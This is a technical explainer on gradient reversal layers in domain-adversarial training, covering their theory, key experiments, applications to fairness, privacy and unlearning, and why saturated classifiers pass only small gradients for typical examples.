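# Gradient reversal layers: how they work, and why the classifier and the feature extractor need gradients of different sizes

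## Erasing information from a network's internal representations

A gradient reversal layer is a component used during training to make a neural network discard one kind of information, such as which camera took a photograph, the gender of a job applicant, or whether a passage of text is toxic. An auxiliary classifier learns to detect this information from the network's internal activations. The layer flips the sign of the gradient that flows back from the classifier, so the rest of the network learns to make detection harder.

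*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer for image recognition. A few months later, *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) presented much the same training scheme for classifying product reviews. The two groups then combined their work in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) traces the adversarial idea to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a network learned a code in which no entry could be predicted from the others.

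### Representations, classifiers and gradients

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. The list that a chosen layer produces is the network's representation of the input, and the layers up to and including that one form the feature extractor. Nobody specifies what the entries in this list should mean. After training on images of digits, some entries will probably respond to strokes and curves, but others may respond to the background colour if it varies in the data.

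To find out whether a representation contains some piece of information, one can train a classifier on it. The simplest kind multiplies each entry by a weight, sums the results and a constant into a score a, and converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives 0.95, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. With more than two classes, a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Larger classifiers have one or two more layers before this last step.

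Training also needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is, usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The loss is 0.05 at p = 0.95, 0.69 at p = 0.5, and 3.0 at p = 0.05, so it is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights, and the loss gradually falls.

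Backpropagation computes all these slopes in one sweep with the chain rule from calculus. Take a toy network that has a single number at each stage. A weight v in the feature extractor determines the representation r, which determines the score a, which determines the loss L. Then

dL/dv = dL/da × da/dr × dr/dv

The computation starts with the leftmost factor, at the loss, and works back towards the input. By the time it reaches the feature extractor, it has multiplied the first two factors into dL/dr, the slope of the loss with respect to the representation. (In a real network this is also a list, with one slope per entry.) The classifier's loss affects the feature extractor's weights only through dL/dr, so changing dL/dr at this point changes what the feature extractor learns without changing the classifier's own update. A gradient reversal layer does this by multiplying dL/dr by a negative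 number.

### Familiar digits on an unfamiliar background

Ganin and Lempitsky were working on domain adaptation rather than secrecy. Labels cost money, and a network trained on one source of data, or domain, often fails on another. Domain adaptation means transferring what a network learns from a source domain with labels to a target domain without them. For example, someone might have thousands of film reviews with ratings and want to classify book reviews, or have computer-generated images, which come with free labels, and want to recognise objects in real photographs.

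An experiment by Ganin and colleagues shows how bad the failure can be. Their source domain was MNIST, a standard collection of labelled handwritten digits on a plain background. They made the target domain, MNIST-M, by blending MNIST digits with patches from colour photographs. The blend takes the absolute difference of the two images at each pixel, which in effect inverts the photograph wherever the digit has ink. People can still read the digits easily. A network trained only on MNIST classified 52.25% of them correctly, while the same kind of network trained on labelled MNIST-M images reached 95.96%. The gap of nearly 44 percentage points came from the change in background, which has nothing to do with which digit is shown.

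Ganin and colleagues then trained a network on batches that were half labelled MNIST digits and half unlabelled MNIST-M images, using a gradient reversal layer to make it hard to tell from the representation which dataset an image came from. Accuracy on MNIST-M rose to 76.66%, closing a bit more than half of the gap. But the method did not improve on an unadapted network's accuracy of about 25% when they went from MNIST to photographs of house numbers, a much larger jump.

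People still use the layer for this purpose. *Leveraging Gradient Reversal Loss and Multitask Learning for Datasets-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies it to detectors of fake audio, so that the representation contains less information about which dataset a clip came from and the detector works better on other datasets. *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026) applies it to a program that scores how well a generated sound matches a text description. The classifier predicts which model generated the sound, and the aim is for the scorer to also work on sounds from models outside its training data.

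### Why indistinguishable representations should help

The label predictor, the part of the network that predicts the digit, receives only the representation. If representations of target images have the same distribution as those of source images, the label predictor gets the kind of input it was trained on. Background texture differs between the two domains, so the feature extractor must discard it to make the domains indistinguishable, but it can keep stroke shape, which is common to both.

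This is a hope more than a proof. Matching the two clouds of representations doesn't guarantee that a target 3 lands among the source 3s; it might land among the 8s, and the clouds would match just as well. A theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) makes room for this possibility. For any classifier in a chosen family,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance between the domains + error of the best joint classifier

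The distance has a slightly odd definition. Take two classifiers from the family and measure how often they disagree with each other on source data and how often on target data. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair can produce, so it runs from 0 to 2. The best joint classifier is the single member of the family with the lowest sum of source error and target error, and the last term is that sum. (Ben-David and colleagues write it as λ, a letter that papers on gradient reversal generally use for something else.)

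The proof compares the given classifier, h, with the best joint classifier, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on target data. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on source data plus half the distance. They can disagree on source data only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these inequalities gives the bound, whose last term is the sum of the source and target errors of h*. Estimating the distance from finite samples adds a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

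Unlabelled target data are enough to estimate the distance, and source labels are enough to estimate the source error. The last term requires target labels, which aren't available, so in practice people assume that it is small. The erasure itself can make this assumption false. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* proves that when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains, closely matching the representations imposes a lower bound on the combined error.

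The bound is also loose. When two domains are easy to tell apart, half the distance is close to 1, so the bound holds even for a classifier that gets nearly every target example wrong. It is more useful as a list of terms to keep small than as a forecast of accuracy.

### Measuring the distance with a classifier

Searching over all pairs of classifiers is hopeless in practice. In an earlier paper, *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proposed a substitute that anyone can compute. Label every source example 0 and every target example 1, train a domain classifier to tell them apart from their representations, and measure its error ε on examples that it did not train on. The proxy distance is

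2(1 − 2ε)

A domain classifier that performs at chance has an error ε of 0.5, which gives a proxy distance of 0. An error of 0.05 gives a distance of 1.8, close to the maximum of 2.

They tried this on a program that labels words by part of speech, trained on the Wall Street Journal and applied to biomedical abstracts. They compared three representations of the words: the raw list of about three million yes-or-no features, a random projection of that list down to 200 numbers, and a representation from structural correspondence learning, a method that describes features by how often they occur together with "pivot" features common in both kinds of text. The domain classifier's errors below are calculated from their proxy distances.

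| Representation | Training loss on source | Domain classifier's error | Proxy distance | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.003 | 0.05 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.44 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.45 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection hides the domain almost as well as structural correspondence learning does, but its error is by far the highest because it scrambles the information the main task needs along with everything else. A representation that is the same for every input would hide the domain perfectly but be useless. Adversarial training therefore always includes a main task, whose loss pushes the network to keep the information that task needs.

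The evidence from product reviews is less clear. Ganin and colleagues used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, with each category in turn as source and target. Adversarial training brought the proxy distance clearly below that of an ordinary network, but average accuracy over the twelve pairs rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%. A different technique, which learns features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies, produced representations with a larger proxy distance than the raw data, yet it raised the ordinary network's average to 80.3%. Adding adversarial training to these features reduced the distance and raised the average to 81.3%.

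The larger distance doesn't strictly contradict the theory, though Ganin and colleagues concede that it seems to. The theory gives only an upper bound, and the other terms in it can improve while the distance grows. Still, a small distance is clearly neither sufficient nor necessary for good transfer, and the large gain on MNIST-M is no reason to expect the same everywhere.

A domain classifier may fail to tell the domains apart only because it is too weak. For the bound to apply, Ganin and Lempitsky need the family of domain classifiers to be rich enough to express every pattern of disagreement between two label predictors. They suggest building such a classifier from two copies of the label predictor and a small network that detects when the copies disagree. In the joint paper's image experiments, the domain classifier was just a few ordinary layers, a choice Ganin and colleagues admit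 was arbitrary.

If a domain classifier's failure is a sign that the distance between the domains is small, one can train the feature extractor to make the classifier fail, while continuing to train the classifier so that it remains a fair test. Ajakan and colleagues did this with a single hidden layer and a sigmoid classifier on top of it.

### Hiding other things

The same procedure can hide labels other than the domain. Edwards and Storkey point out that one can treat the values of any sensitive variable, such as gender or race, as different domains. In this more general setting, the classifier is called an adversarial classifier.

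Their first use was fairness. Deleting the gender column from a dataset doesn't stop a model from favouring one gender, because other columns correlate with gender and the information leaks back in through them. Edwards and Storkey instead learned representations of census records that were useful for predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year but uninformative about gender. They did the same for hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission and the hidden attribute was race. (They updated the two sides in alternation and did not use a reversal layer, but the contest between the two is the same.)

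The proxy distance limits how differently a program can treat the two groups when it makes yes-or-no decisions from the representation. The program's discrimination is the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes". Because its decisions can also serve as guesses about group membership, its discrimination can't exceed half the distance computed from the best adversarial classifier of the same family. If that classifier has an error of 0.45 with both groups weighted equally, the distance is 0.2, and the two groups' rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. This limit applies to every program in the family, including those not considered during training. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, a 2026 paper on hiring scores, uses a reversal layer for the same purpose, with one classifier that predicts the score from a shared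 representation and another that predicts gender through the layer.

The second use was to protect privacy. Edwards and Storkey trained a network to remove surnames printed across photographs of faces, without training it on pairs showing the same face with and without the text. Training required only some images with text, other images without, and an adversarial classifier that learned to tell the cleaned images from those that never had text. They did need a small number of pairs to evaluate the model and choose its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust. With language models, the concern is that others could infer sensitive information from representations exported from the system that made them. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) studies how much information leaks this way and describes gradient reversal as a widely used way to reduce the leakage.

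More recently, in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tried to make an image classifier forget some of its training examples, as if it had never trained on them. Their two domains are the examples to forget and comparable unseen examples. They work on representations because a network's outputs can make it appear to have forgotten the examples while its intermediate layers still hold recoverable traces of them.

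*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language models. Each prompt in the data has a toxic continuation and a benign one. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), the adversarial classifier predicts which continuation the representation came from, and a reversal layer trains the model to make the two kinds of representation indistinguishable. The main task here is ordinary writing, so a second loss keeps the model's predictions on benign text close to those of a frozen copy of the original.

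## How the gradient reversal layer works

In all of these uses, training has to adjust the adversarial classifier to lower its loss and adjust the feature extractor to raise that same loss. Gradient descent on a single loss can't do both, because it adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient reversal layer allows one ordinary training step to make both adjustments.

### Three parts and a saddle point

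Ganin and colleagues call their design a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. It consists of a feature extractor with weights θf, a label predictor with weights θy and a domain classifier with weights θd. The domain classifier is needed only during training, after which one can discard it and keep the other two parts.

Let Ly be the label predictor's cross-entropy loss and Ld the domain classifier's. The objective is

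E = (average Ly on source examples) − λ × (average Ld on source examples + average Ld on target examples)

Target examples have no class labels, so they affect training only through the domain loss Ld. The larger the reversal weight λ, the more training favors confusing the domain classifier over accuracy on the main task.

Training aims to find values of θf and θy that minimize E and a value of θd that maximizes it. Because Ld has a minus sign in E, maximizing E over θd minimizes the domain classifier's loss, while minimizing E over θf favors a representation that keeps Ly low and Ld high. A point that meets both conditions is a saddle point, where neither the domain classifier nor the rest of the network can do better by changing only its own weights.

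To search for one, Ganin and colleagues repeat three updates, where μ is the learning rate, the small multiple that scales each step:

θf ← θf − μ (∂Ly/∂θf − λ ∂Ld/∂θf)

θy ← θy − μ ∂Ly/∂θy

θd ← θd − μλ ∂Ld/∂θd

Each ∂L/∂θ is the list of slopes of one loss with respect to one part's weights, with all other weights held fixed. The second and third updates are plain gradient descent. The first would be too if it had a plus sign inside the brackets, but then the feature extractor would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart. (Steps like these can also circle a saddle point without ever settling on it.)

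No single loss can have these updates as its gradient descent steps. If one did, its slope in θf would contain −λ ∂Ld/∂θf, and its slope in θd would be λ ∂Ld/∂θd. Differentiating the first expression with respect to θd and the second with respect to θf should give the same result, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. But the results have opposite signs, so they can be equal only if both are zero, which would mean that the representation had no effect on what the domain classifier learns.

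The gradient reversal layer makes it unnecessary to compute the two gradients separately, or to alternate between updating the classifier and the feature extractor as Edwards and Storkey did.

### Two rules that contradict each other

The layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The label predictor connects directly to the feature extractor, so the layer doesn't affect its gradient. It has no weights to learn, and Ganin and Lempitsky define it by one rule for each direction:

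Forward: R(r) = r

Backward: dR/dr = −λI

Here r is the representation, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In the forward pass, the layer passes the representation to the domain classifier unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient ∂Ld/∂r from the domain classifier by −λ and passes the result to the feature extractor.

Ganin and Lempitsky call R a "pseudo-function" because no actual function obeys both rules. In one dimension, the function R(r) = r has a slope of 1 everywhere, so its slope can't also be −λ.

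The reversal works only because it is absent from the forward pass. If the layer instead computed a function with a negative slope, such as −r, the domain classifier would learn weights of the opposite sign. The minus sign from the chain rule would then cancel the one in those weights, and the feature extractor would receive the same gradient as it would without the layer.

Software for training networks allows the contradiction because it doesn't check that an operation's forward and backward rules agree. During automatic differentiation, it records which operations ran, then applies their backward rules in reverse order, without testing whether each one is the true derivative of its forward rule. PyTorch, a widely used library, has a separate tool for that test, which changes the inputs slightly and compares the change in the output with the slopes from the backward rule. In *Failure to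 pass gradient check but the operation is reportedly correct*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user runs the tool on a reversal layer and gets an error. The reply explains that the check can't succeed because the true gradient is 1 and the code deliberately returns −1. Failing the check doesn't prevent the layer from being used in training.

A training step then looks like this:

```
reverse(r, λ):
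    forward:   return r
    backward:  given gradient g, return −λ · g

for each batch of x_source, y_source, x_target:
    r_source = feature_extractor(x_source)
    r_target = feature_extractor(x_target)

    label_loss  = cross_entropy(label_predictor(r_source), y_source)
    domain_loss = cross_entropy(domain_classifier(reverse(r_source, λ)), SOURCE)
                + cross_entropy(domain_classifier(reverse(r_target, λ)), TARGET)

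    gradients = backpropagate(label_loss + domain_loss)
    weights   = weights − μ · gradients      # all three parts at once
```

The plus sign between the two losses in the second-last line is easy to get wrong. Ganin and colleagues print a minus sign before the domain loss in the corresponding formula, even though their layer already reverses the gradient. Taken literally, this would reverse the feature extractor's domain gradient twice, so the extractor would make the domains easier to distinguish. It would also reverse the domain classifier's own gradient, so the classifier would learn to give wrong answers. The formula in Ganin and Lempitsky's earlier paper has the plus sign, which gives the intended updates. In the code of dalib, a PyTorch library for domain adaptation, the domain loss is likewise an ordinary cross-entropy to minimise, and only the layer changes a sign.

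### One example, forwards and backwards

A network with a single number at each stage can show the direction of each update. Let the input be x = 1. The feature extractor multiplies it by v = 2, so the representation is r = 2. The label predictor multiplies r by w = 0.25, the domain classifier multiplies r by u = 0.5, and each applies the sigmoid function to its result. The example comes from the source domain and has the label 1. The domain classifier outputs the probability of "source", so both classifiers should output a probability close to 1. Let λ = 1 and μ = 0.1.

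In the forward pass, the label predictor's score is 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.622 and a loss of 0.474. The domain classifier's score is 1, which gives a probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313. The reversal layer does not affect these numbers.

The backward pass starts with the slope of each loss with respect to its score, then uses the chain rule to compute the remaining gradients. For a sigmoid followed by cross-entropy, this slope is the output probability minus the correct answer, which gives 0.6225 − 1 = −0.3775 for the label predictor and 0.7311 − 1 = −0.2689 for the domain classifier.

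| Slope | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Label loss, with respect to w | −0.3775 × 2 | −0.755 |
| Domain loss, with respect to u | −0.2689 × 2 | −0.538 |
| Label loss, with respect to r | −0.3775 × 0.25 | −0.094 |
| Domain loss, with respect to r, before the layer | −0.2689 × 0.5 | −0.134 |
| Domain loss, with respect to r, after the layer | −1 × −0.134 | +0.134 |

Gradient descent subtracts a tenth of each slope from its weight. w rises from 0.25 to 0.326 and u rises from 0.5 to 0.554, so both classifiers give the right answer a higher probability. The slope for the feature extractor's weight v is the sum of the two slopes at r, multiplied by x = 1, or −0.094 + 0.134 = +0.040. v therefore falls from 2 to 1.996, which makes r slightly smaller and the example slightly less recognisable as a source example. Without the layer, the sum would have been −0.229, and v would have risen to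 2.023.

The two losses push v in opposite directions here. A larger r would help the label predictor, but it would also help the domain classifier. At λ = 1, the domain loss has the stronger effect on v. With λ below about 0.70, the label loss would have had the stronger effect, and v would have risen.

A target example with the same representation would have the opposite effect. The domain classifier still outputs 0.731, but the correct answer is now 0, so the slope at its score is +0.731. At the representation this becomes +0.366, and after the layer −0.366, which raises v and makes the example look more like a source example. In a full-sized network, these opposite pushes draw the source and target representations together. The layer reverses the signs of the gradients but keeps their relative sizes, so the gradient from the source example, which the classifier got right, is only about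 a third as large as the gradient from the target example, which it got wrong.

### Raising the reversal weight during training

At the start of training, the domain classifier has random weights, so the gradient it sends back is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore start with a reversal weight of zero and increase it as training goes on:

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10t)) − 1

where t is the fraction of training completed, running from 0 to 1. This gives λ = 0 at t = 0, 0.46 at t = 0.1 and 0.99 at t = 0.5. Most of the increase comes early, and for the second half of training the reversal runs at practically full strength. They used the 10 in all their experiments with deep networks and did not tune it.

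The schedule should apply only to the feature extractor. In the three updates above, λ also multiplies the domain classifier's step, so the classifier would not learn while λ = 0, and it would still be close to random when its gradient began to affect the feature extractor. In their experiments with deep networks, Ganin and colleagues kept λ at 1 in the classifier's update, so that the classifier trained as fast as the label predictor. They note that using λ in both updates and dividing the classifier's learning rate by λ would give the same result.

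The pseudocode does this automatically, because its λ is inside the layer and scales only the gradient passed back to the feature extractor. The joint paper instead defines the layer with a multiplier of −1 and puts λ in front of the domain loss. Anyone who implements that version with the schedule has to correct the classifier's learning rate separately.

Software can also change the schedule without anyone noticing. The layer in dalib sets λ from the number of training iterations rather than the fraction of training completed. With its default settings, λ reaches 0.46 after 1,000 iterations, however long the run is. This matches the original schedule for a run of 10,000 iterations, but in a run of 100,000, λ passes 0.98 after 5% of training.

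More than a decade later, researchers still use this schedule, though some now adjust it. Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, try 1, 5, 10 and 20 in place of the fixed 10. With a value of 1, the formula reaches only 0.46 by the end of training. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), which compares adaptation methods for predicting people's aesthetic ratings of images, chooses the length of the schedule so that the domain classifier's accuracy stays near 50%. This criterion is convenient because it needs no labels from the target domain, but a domain classifier that is too weak would also meet it.

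### The first experiments

Ganin and colleagues began with a two-dimensional problem. The source data were 300 points forming two interlocking crescents, or "moons", one for each class. The target data were another 300 unlabeled points from the same shapes, rotated by 35 degrees. Two networks, each with 15 hidden units, learned to separate the classes. Both also trained a domain classifier, but the reversed gradient reached the hidden layer in only one of them, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reversal.

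The ordinary network classified the source points well but made mistakes on the rotated ones, while the adversarial network classified every point in both sets correctly. Inside the ordinary network, some target points formed clusters with no source points among them, and the tips of opposite moons nearly overlapped. In the adversarial network, the target points were spread evenly among the source points, and the four tips were far apart. Many hidden units in the ordinary network produced lines that roughly followed the angle of rotation, as a domain classifier needs. The two most common patterns of this kind were absent from the adversarial network.

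#### Twelve pairs of review categories

The Amazon experiment was a harder test. Each review was a list of 5,000 features recording its words and pairs of adjacent words, and the task was to tell reviews with four or five stars from those with three or fewer. For each of the twelve pairs of categories, the network was trained on 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews, then tested on another 3,000 to 6,000 target reviews. The baselines were the same network without the adversarial part and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible gap.

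Choosing λ is difficult in such a test because the method is meant for people who have no labelled target data on which to compare values. Ganin and colleagues used a procedure called reverse validation to compare nine values between 0.01 and 1. For each value, they trained a network to go from source to target, used it to label the target reviews, and then trained a second network in the other direction on those predicted labels. They scored the value by the second network's error on held-out source reviews, which have true labels.

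The adversarial network had the highest accuracy on eight of the twelve pairs and tied with the ordinary network on a ninth, electronics to kitchen appliances. It was less accurate than both the ordinary network and the support vector machine from books to DVDs (78.4%, against 79.0% and 79.9%) and from books to electronics (73.3%, against 74.7% and 74.8%). From DVDs to books, it beat the ordinary network but was two points behind the support vector machine. Many of the wins were small. On all three pairs with kitchen appliances as the source, the adversarial network beat the ordinary one by 0.2 points or less.

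A statistical test gave the adversarial network a 0.87 probability of being better than the ordinary network and a 0.83 probability of being better than the support vector machine. Both are below the 0.95 that researchers conventionally require, though Ganin and colleagues treat the results as a success.

The results were more varied when all three methods started from the features learned by reconstructing corrupted reviews. The adversarial network scored 4.1 points higher than the ordinary one from DVDs to electronics and 3.4 points higher from books to electronics. But it had the highest score, without a tie, on only six pairs, and from kitchen appliances to books it scored 71.8%, against 76.9% for the support vector machine.

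#### Digits and traffic signs

The clearest gains came from images. Besides the MNIST-M experiment, Ganin and colleagues tested three transfers. The first went from about 500,000 pictures of numbers, generated from Windows fonts with varying colours, positions and blur, to photographs of house numbers. The second went from house numbers to MNIST. The third went from 100,000 generated pictures of traffic signs in 43 classes to real photographs of signs.

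The table gives accuracy on the target domain in per cent. Subspace alignment is an earlier method that lines up the main directions of variation in the two datasets. Ganin and colleagues gave it an advantage by tuning its most important setting to maximise its accuracy on the target test data. The last two columns show how much the reversal layer closed the gap between the unadapted network and a network trained on labelled target data, first in the joint paper and then in Ganin and Lempitsky's earlier one.

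| Source → target | No adaptation | Subspace alignment | Reversal layer | Trained on target | Gap closed, joint paper | Gap closed, earlier paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.25 | 56.90 | 76.66 | 95.96 | 56% | 58% |
| Synthetic numbers → house numbers | 86.74 | 86.44 | 91.09 | 92.20 | 80% | 66% |
| House numbers → MNIST | 54.90 | 59.32 | 73.85 | 99.42 | 43% | 29% |
| Synthetic signs → real signs | 79.00 | 81.65 | 88.65 | 99.80 | 46% | 57% |

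(For MNIST-M the joint paper prints 52.9%, but its own accuracies give 55.8%.)

The layer beat subspace alignment by a wide margin every time. The sizes of the gains are less dependable, because two versions of the same experiments gave different results. The unadapted network's accuracy on real traffic signs was 74.0% in the earlier paper and 79.0% in the later one, and the share of the gap closed differed by 10 points or more on three of the four transfers. Neither paper reports a margin of error for these results.

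Transfer from house numbers to MNIST worked, but transfer from MNIST to house numbers failed. Ganin and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how far apart the domains are before adaptation. House numbers vary a lot, so the two datasets already overlap considerably in the representations of a network trained on them, whereas they are well separated in a network trained only on MNIST.

They also tested the method on Office, a much smaller set of photographs of everyday objects in 31 categories, starting from a network already trained on a large set of other images. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.0% with Amazon product pictures as the source and webcam images as the target. Between webcam images and photographs from a digital SLR camera, the unadapted network already scored above 96%, and the layer added 0.3 points in one direction and 1.4 in the other. The last experiment was on recognising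 the same person in images from different cameras. Given enough iterations, adversarial training improved the results on all eight pairs of datasets.

Ganin and colleagues noticed that target accuracy on the Office dataset fell slightly late in training while source accuracy kept rising. The drop was far larger with the domain classifier switched off. Some of the layer's benefit may therefore come from reducing overfitting in general, in addition to any matching of the two domains.

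#### The original method on newer problems

Two papers from November 2026 apply DANN to medical images and speech, with very different results. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (Hossain, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the original design and schedule to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Five datasets from different institutions give twenty pairs of source and target. The models are scored by the probability that they rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random normal one. Adaptation raised the average score from 0.830 to 0.866.

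Kaloga and Kodrasi use DANN as a baseline for recognising emotions in speech. They keep a large pretrained speech model fixed and adapt only a small network on top of it. Compared with no adaptation, DANN lowered the average score by 0.1 points between English datasets, 8.2 points between languages and 1.2 points when the target was the source with added noise. It helped on only two of the twelve language pairs, and from French to German it lowered the score by 25.6 points. But on noisy recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, it raised accuracy by 10.2 points.

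The two studies differ in how they select models as well as in their data. For each adapted pair, Hossain and colleagues report the network's best result on the target test data at any time during training. They do this to measure what adaptation can achieve, and they say that it doesn't estimate how a deployed model would perform. Kaloga and Kodrasi choose every setting with source data alone, as anyone without labels for the target domain would have to, so their mixed results are probably the better guide to what such a person should expect from the original method.

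## Why typical examples get the smallest gradient

The correctly classified source example in the worked example above produced a small gradient because of how the method works, not because of the particular numbers chosen. The more confidently the adversarial classifier recognises an example, the less that example changes the feature extractor, even though it most clearly shows the information that the network should hide.

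### One error in both gradients

Take an adversarial classifier with two classes whose score is a weighted sum of the representation's entries, a = w · r. (Adding a constant to the score would change nothing below.) As before, p is the probability that the classifier gives to the example's true class. If the true class is 1, then p = σ(a), the loss is −ln p, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score is

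dL/da = −(1 − p)

The score's slope with respect to w is r, and its slope with respect to r is w. The chain rule therefore gives

dL/dw = −(1 − p) r

dL/dr = −(1 − p) w

The first gradient trains the classifier. The second goes back through the reversal layer, which turns it into λ(1 − p)w, and then trains the feature extractor. For an example of the other class, both gradients change sign but keep the factor 1 − p.

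This factor is the classifier's error on the example, and it scales both gradients. Because w is the same for every example in the batch, the error is the only part of the second gradient whose size differs between examples. The pseudocode that Ganin and colleagues give for a network with one hidden layer has λ times this error in the update of the domain classifier and again in the update of the hidden layer. (Their representation comes out of a sigmoid, which multiplies each entry's gradient by r(1 − r) as well, so entries close to 0 or 1 pass back even less.)

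A larger reversal weight doesn't help typical examples relative to the others. For two examples with true-class probabilities p₁ and p₂, the ratio of the gradients is

λ(1 − p₁)|w| / λ(1 − p₂)|w| = (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)

where |w| is the length of w. Raising λ tenfold multiplies the smallest gradient by ten and the largest by ten too.

The margin m is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) of the true class. The error is therefore 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^m), which is close to e^(−m) once m is above about 3. Each further unit of margin then divides the gradient by about 2.7. The error is 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.000045 at 10. When p is this close to 1, the classifier is saturated, and its loss sends back almost no gradient.

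### Three examples and a frozen classifier

Let w = (2, −1), and take three examples whose true class is 1. The classifier's boundary is the line where the score is 0 and p is 0.5.

| Representation r | Score | p | Error 1 − p | Length of the gradient for r | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0055 | 2.68 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.844 | 0.22 |
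| (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 1.970 | 0.89, on the wrong side |

The typical example, (3, 0), has to move the furthest before the classifier stops classifying it correctly, but it gets by far the smallest gradient. The gradient for the example at (−1, 0) is about 356 times larger, even though the classifier already misclassifies it.

If we freeze the classifier, set λ to 1 and let each representation move by itself with a step size of 0.1, each step subtracts 0.1(1 − p)w from r. This lowers the score by 0.5(1 − p), because the squared length of w is 5. The middle example crosses the boundary on its third step. The typical example needs about 820 steps, and it spends more than 500 of them getting from a score of 6 to a score of 5. Meanwhile, the misclassified example moves away from the boundary by nearly half a unit of score per step, so its score is about −412 when the typical example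 reaches the boundary. A new classifier could then classify it correctly with high confidence by learning that very negative scores also indicate class 1.

Freezing the classifier exaggerates the problem, since real training would correct the classifier long before then. But further training can also make the classifier more confident without making it more accurate. For example, doubling w to (4, −2) changes no decisions but doubles the typical example's score to 12. That example's gradient becomes about 200 times smaller, despite the larger weights, and the ratio of the misclassified example's gradient to the typical example's grows from 356 to about 160,000.

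### More classes, deeper classifiers and Adam

The same factor appears in any classifier that ends in a sigmoid or a softmax and trains with cross-entropy. Written in terms of the margin, the loss is

L = −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−m))

and its slope with respect to m is −(1 − p). Every gradient of the loss has to pass through m, so the gradient for the classifier's weights is −(1 − p) times the slope of m with respect to those weights, and the gradient for the representation is −(1 − p) times the slope of m with respect to r.

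For a softmax over several classes, each with its own weight list, the slope of m with respect to r is the true class's weights minus an average of the other classes' weights. Classes with higher predicted probability count more in that average. The difference is at most as long as the distance between the true class's weights and the furthest of the others, so multiplying it by an error close to zero still gives a small gradient.

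In a deeper classifier, the slope of m with respect to r varies between examples. It could be steeper for typical examples, but it would have to be 356 times steeper to even out the gradients in the example above, and nothing in the training pushes it in that direction. If the classifier's hidden layers use sigmoids, extreme inputs saturate those too, which makes the slope for typical examples even flatter.

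Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch after the contributions of the individual examples have been added together. For every weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, then divides the first by the square root of the second. If all gradients became 100 times smaller, Adam's steps would stay about the same size. But in a batch with just the typical and the misclassified example, the typical one accounts for 0.28% of the total error, and rescaling the sum leaves that share unchanged. In the feature extractor, the sum also includes the gradient of the main task. As the reversed gradient shrinks, the direction of the step depends more on the main task, and Adam can't restore the balance.

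### The case against sharing the error

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a paper on making language models resist harmful instructions and forget unwanted knowledge, argue that this is a conceptual flaw in gradient reversal. In an appendix, they write that the "proper gradient magnitudes for the classifier and main network vary inversely". A representation that is extremely characteristic of its class produces a small gradient because it is easy to classify, but the main network most needs to alter such representations. They add that the opposite holds for a representation on the class boundary. The classifier already can't tell which class it belongs to, so the network has little reason to change it, yet its error is 0.5, half the largest possible value.

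Cross-entropy's weighting suits the classifier, which should learn mainly from difficult examples and little from those it already gets right. The problem arises only because the same error is passed to a feature extractor with the opposite objective. A separate loss for the feature extractor would avoid this, but it would give up the single backward pass that makes the reversal layer convenient.

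Li, Xu and colleagues noticed this before Easley and Farquhar did. In *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Autonomous Driving under Foggy Weather* (2022), they reasoned that an image whose domain is easy to identify has the wrong kind of features and is therefore a hard example for adaptation, so they gave such images a larger reversal weight.

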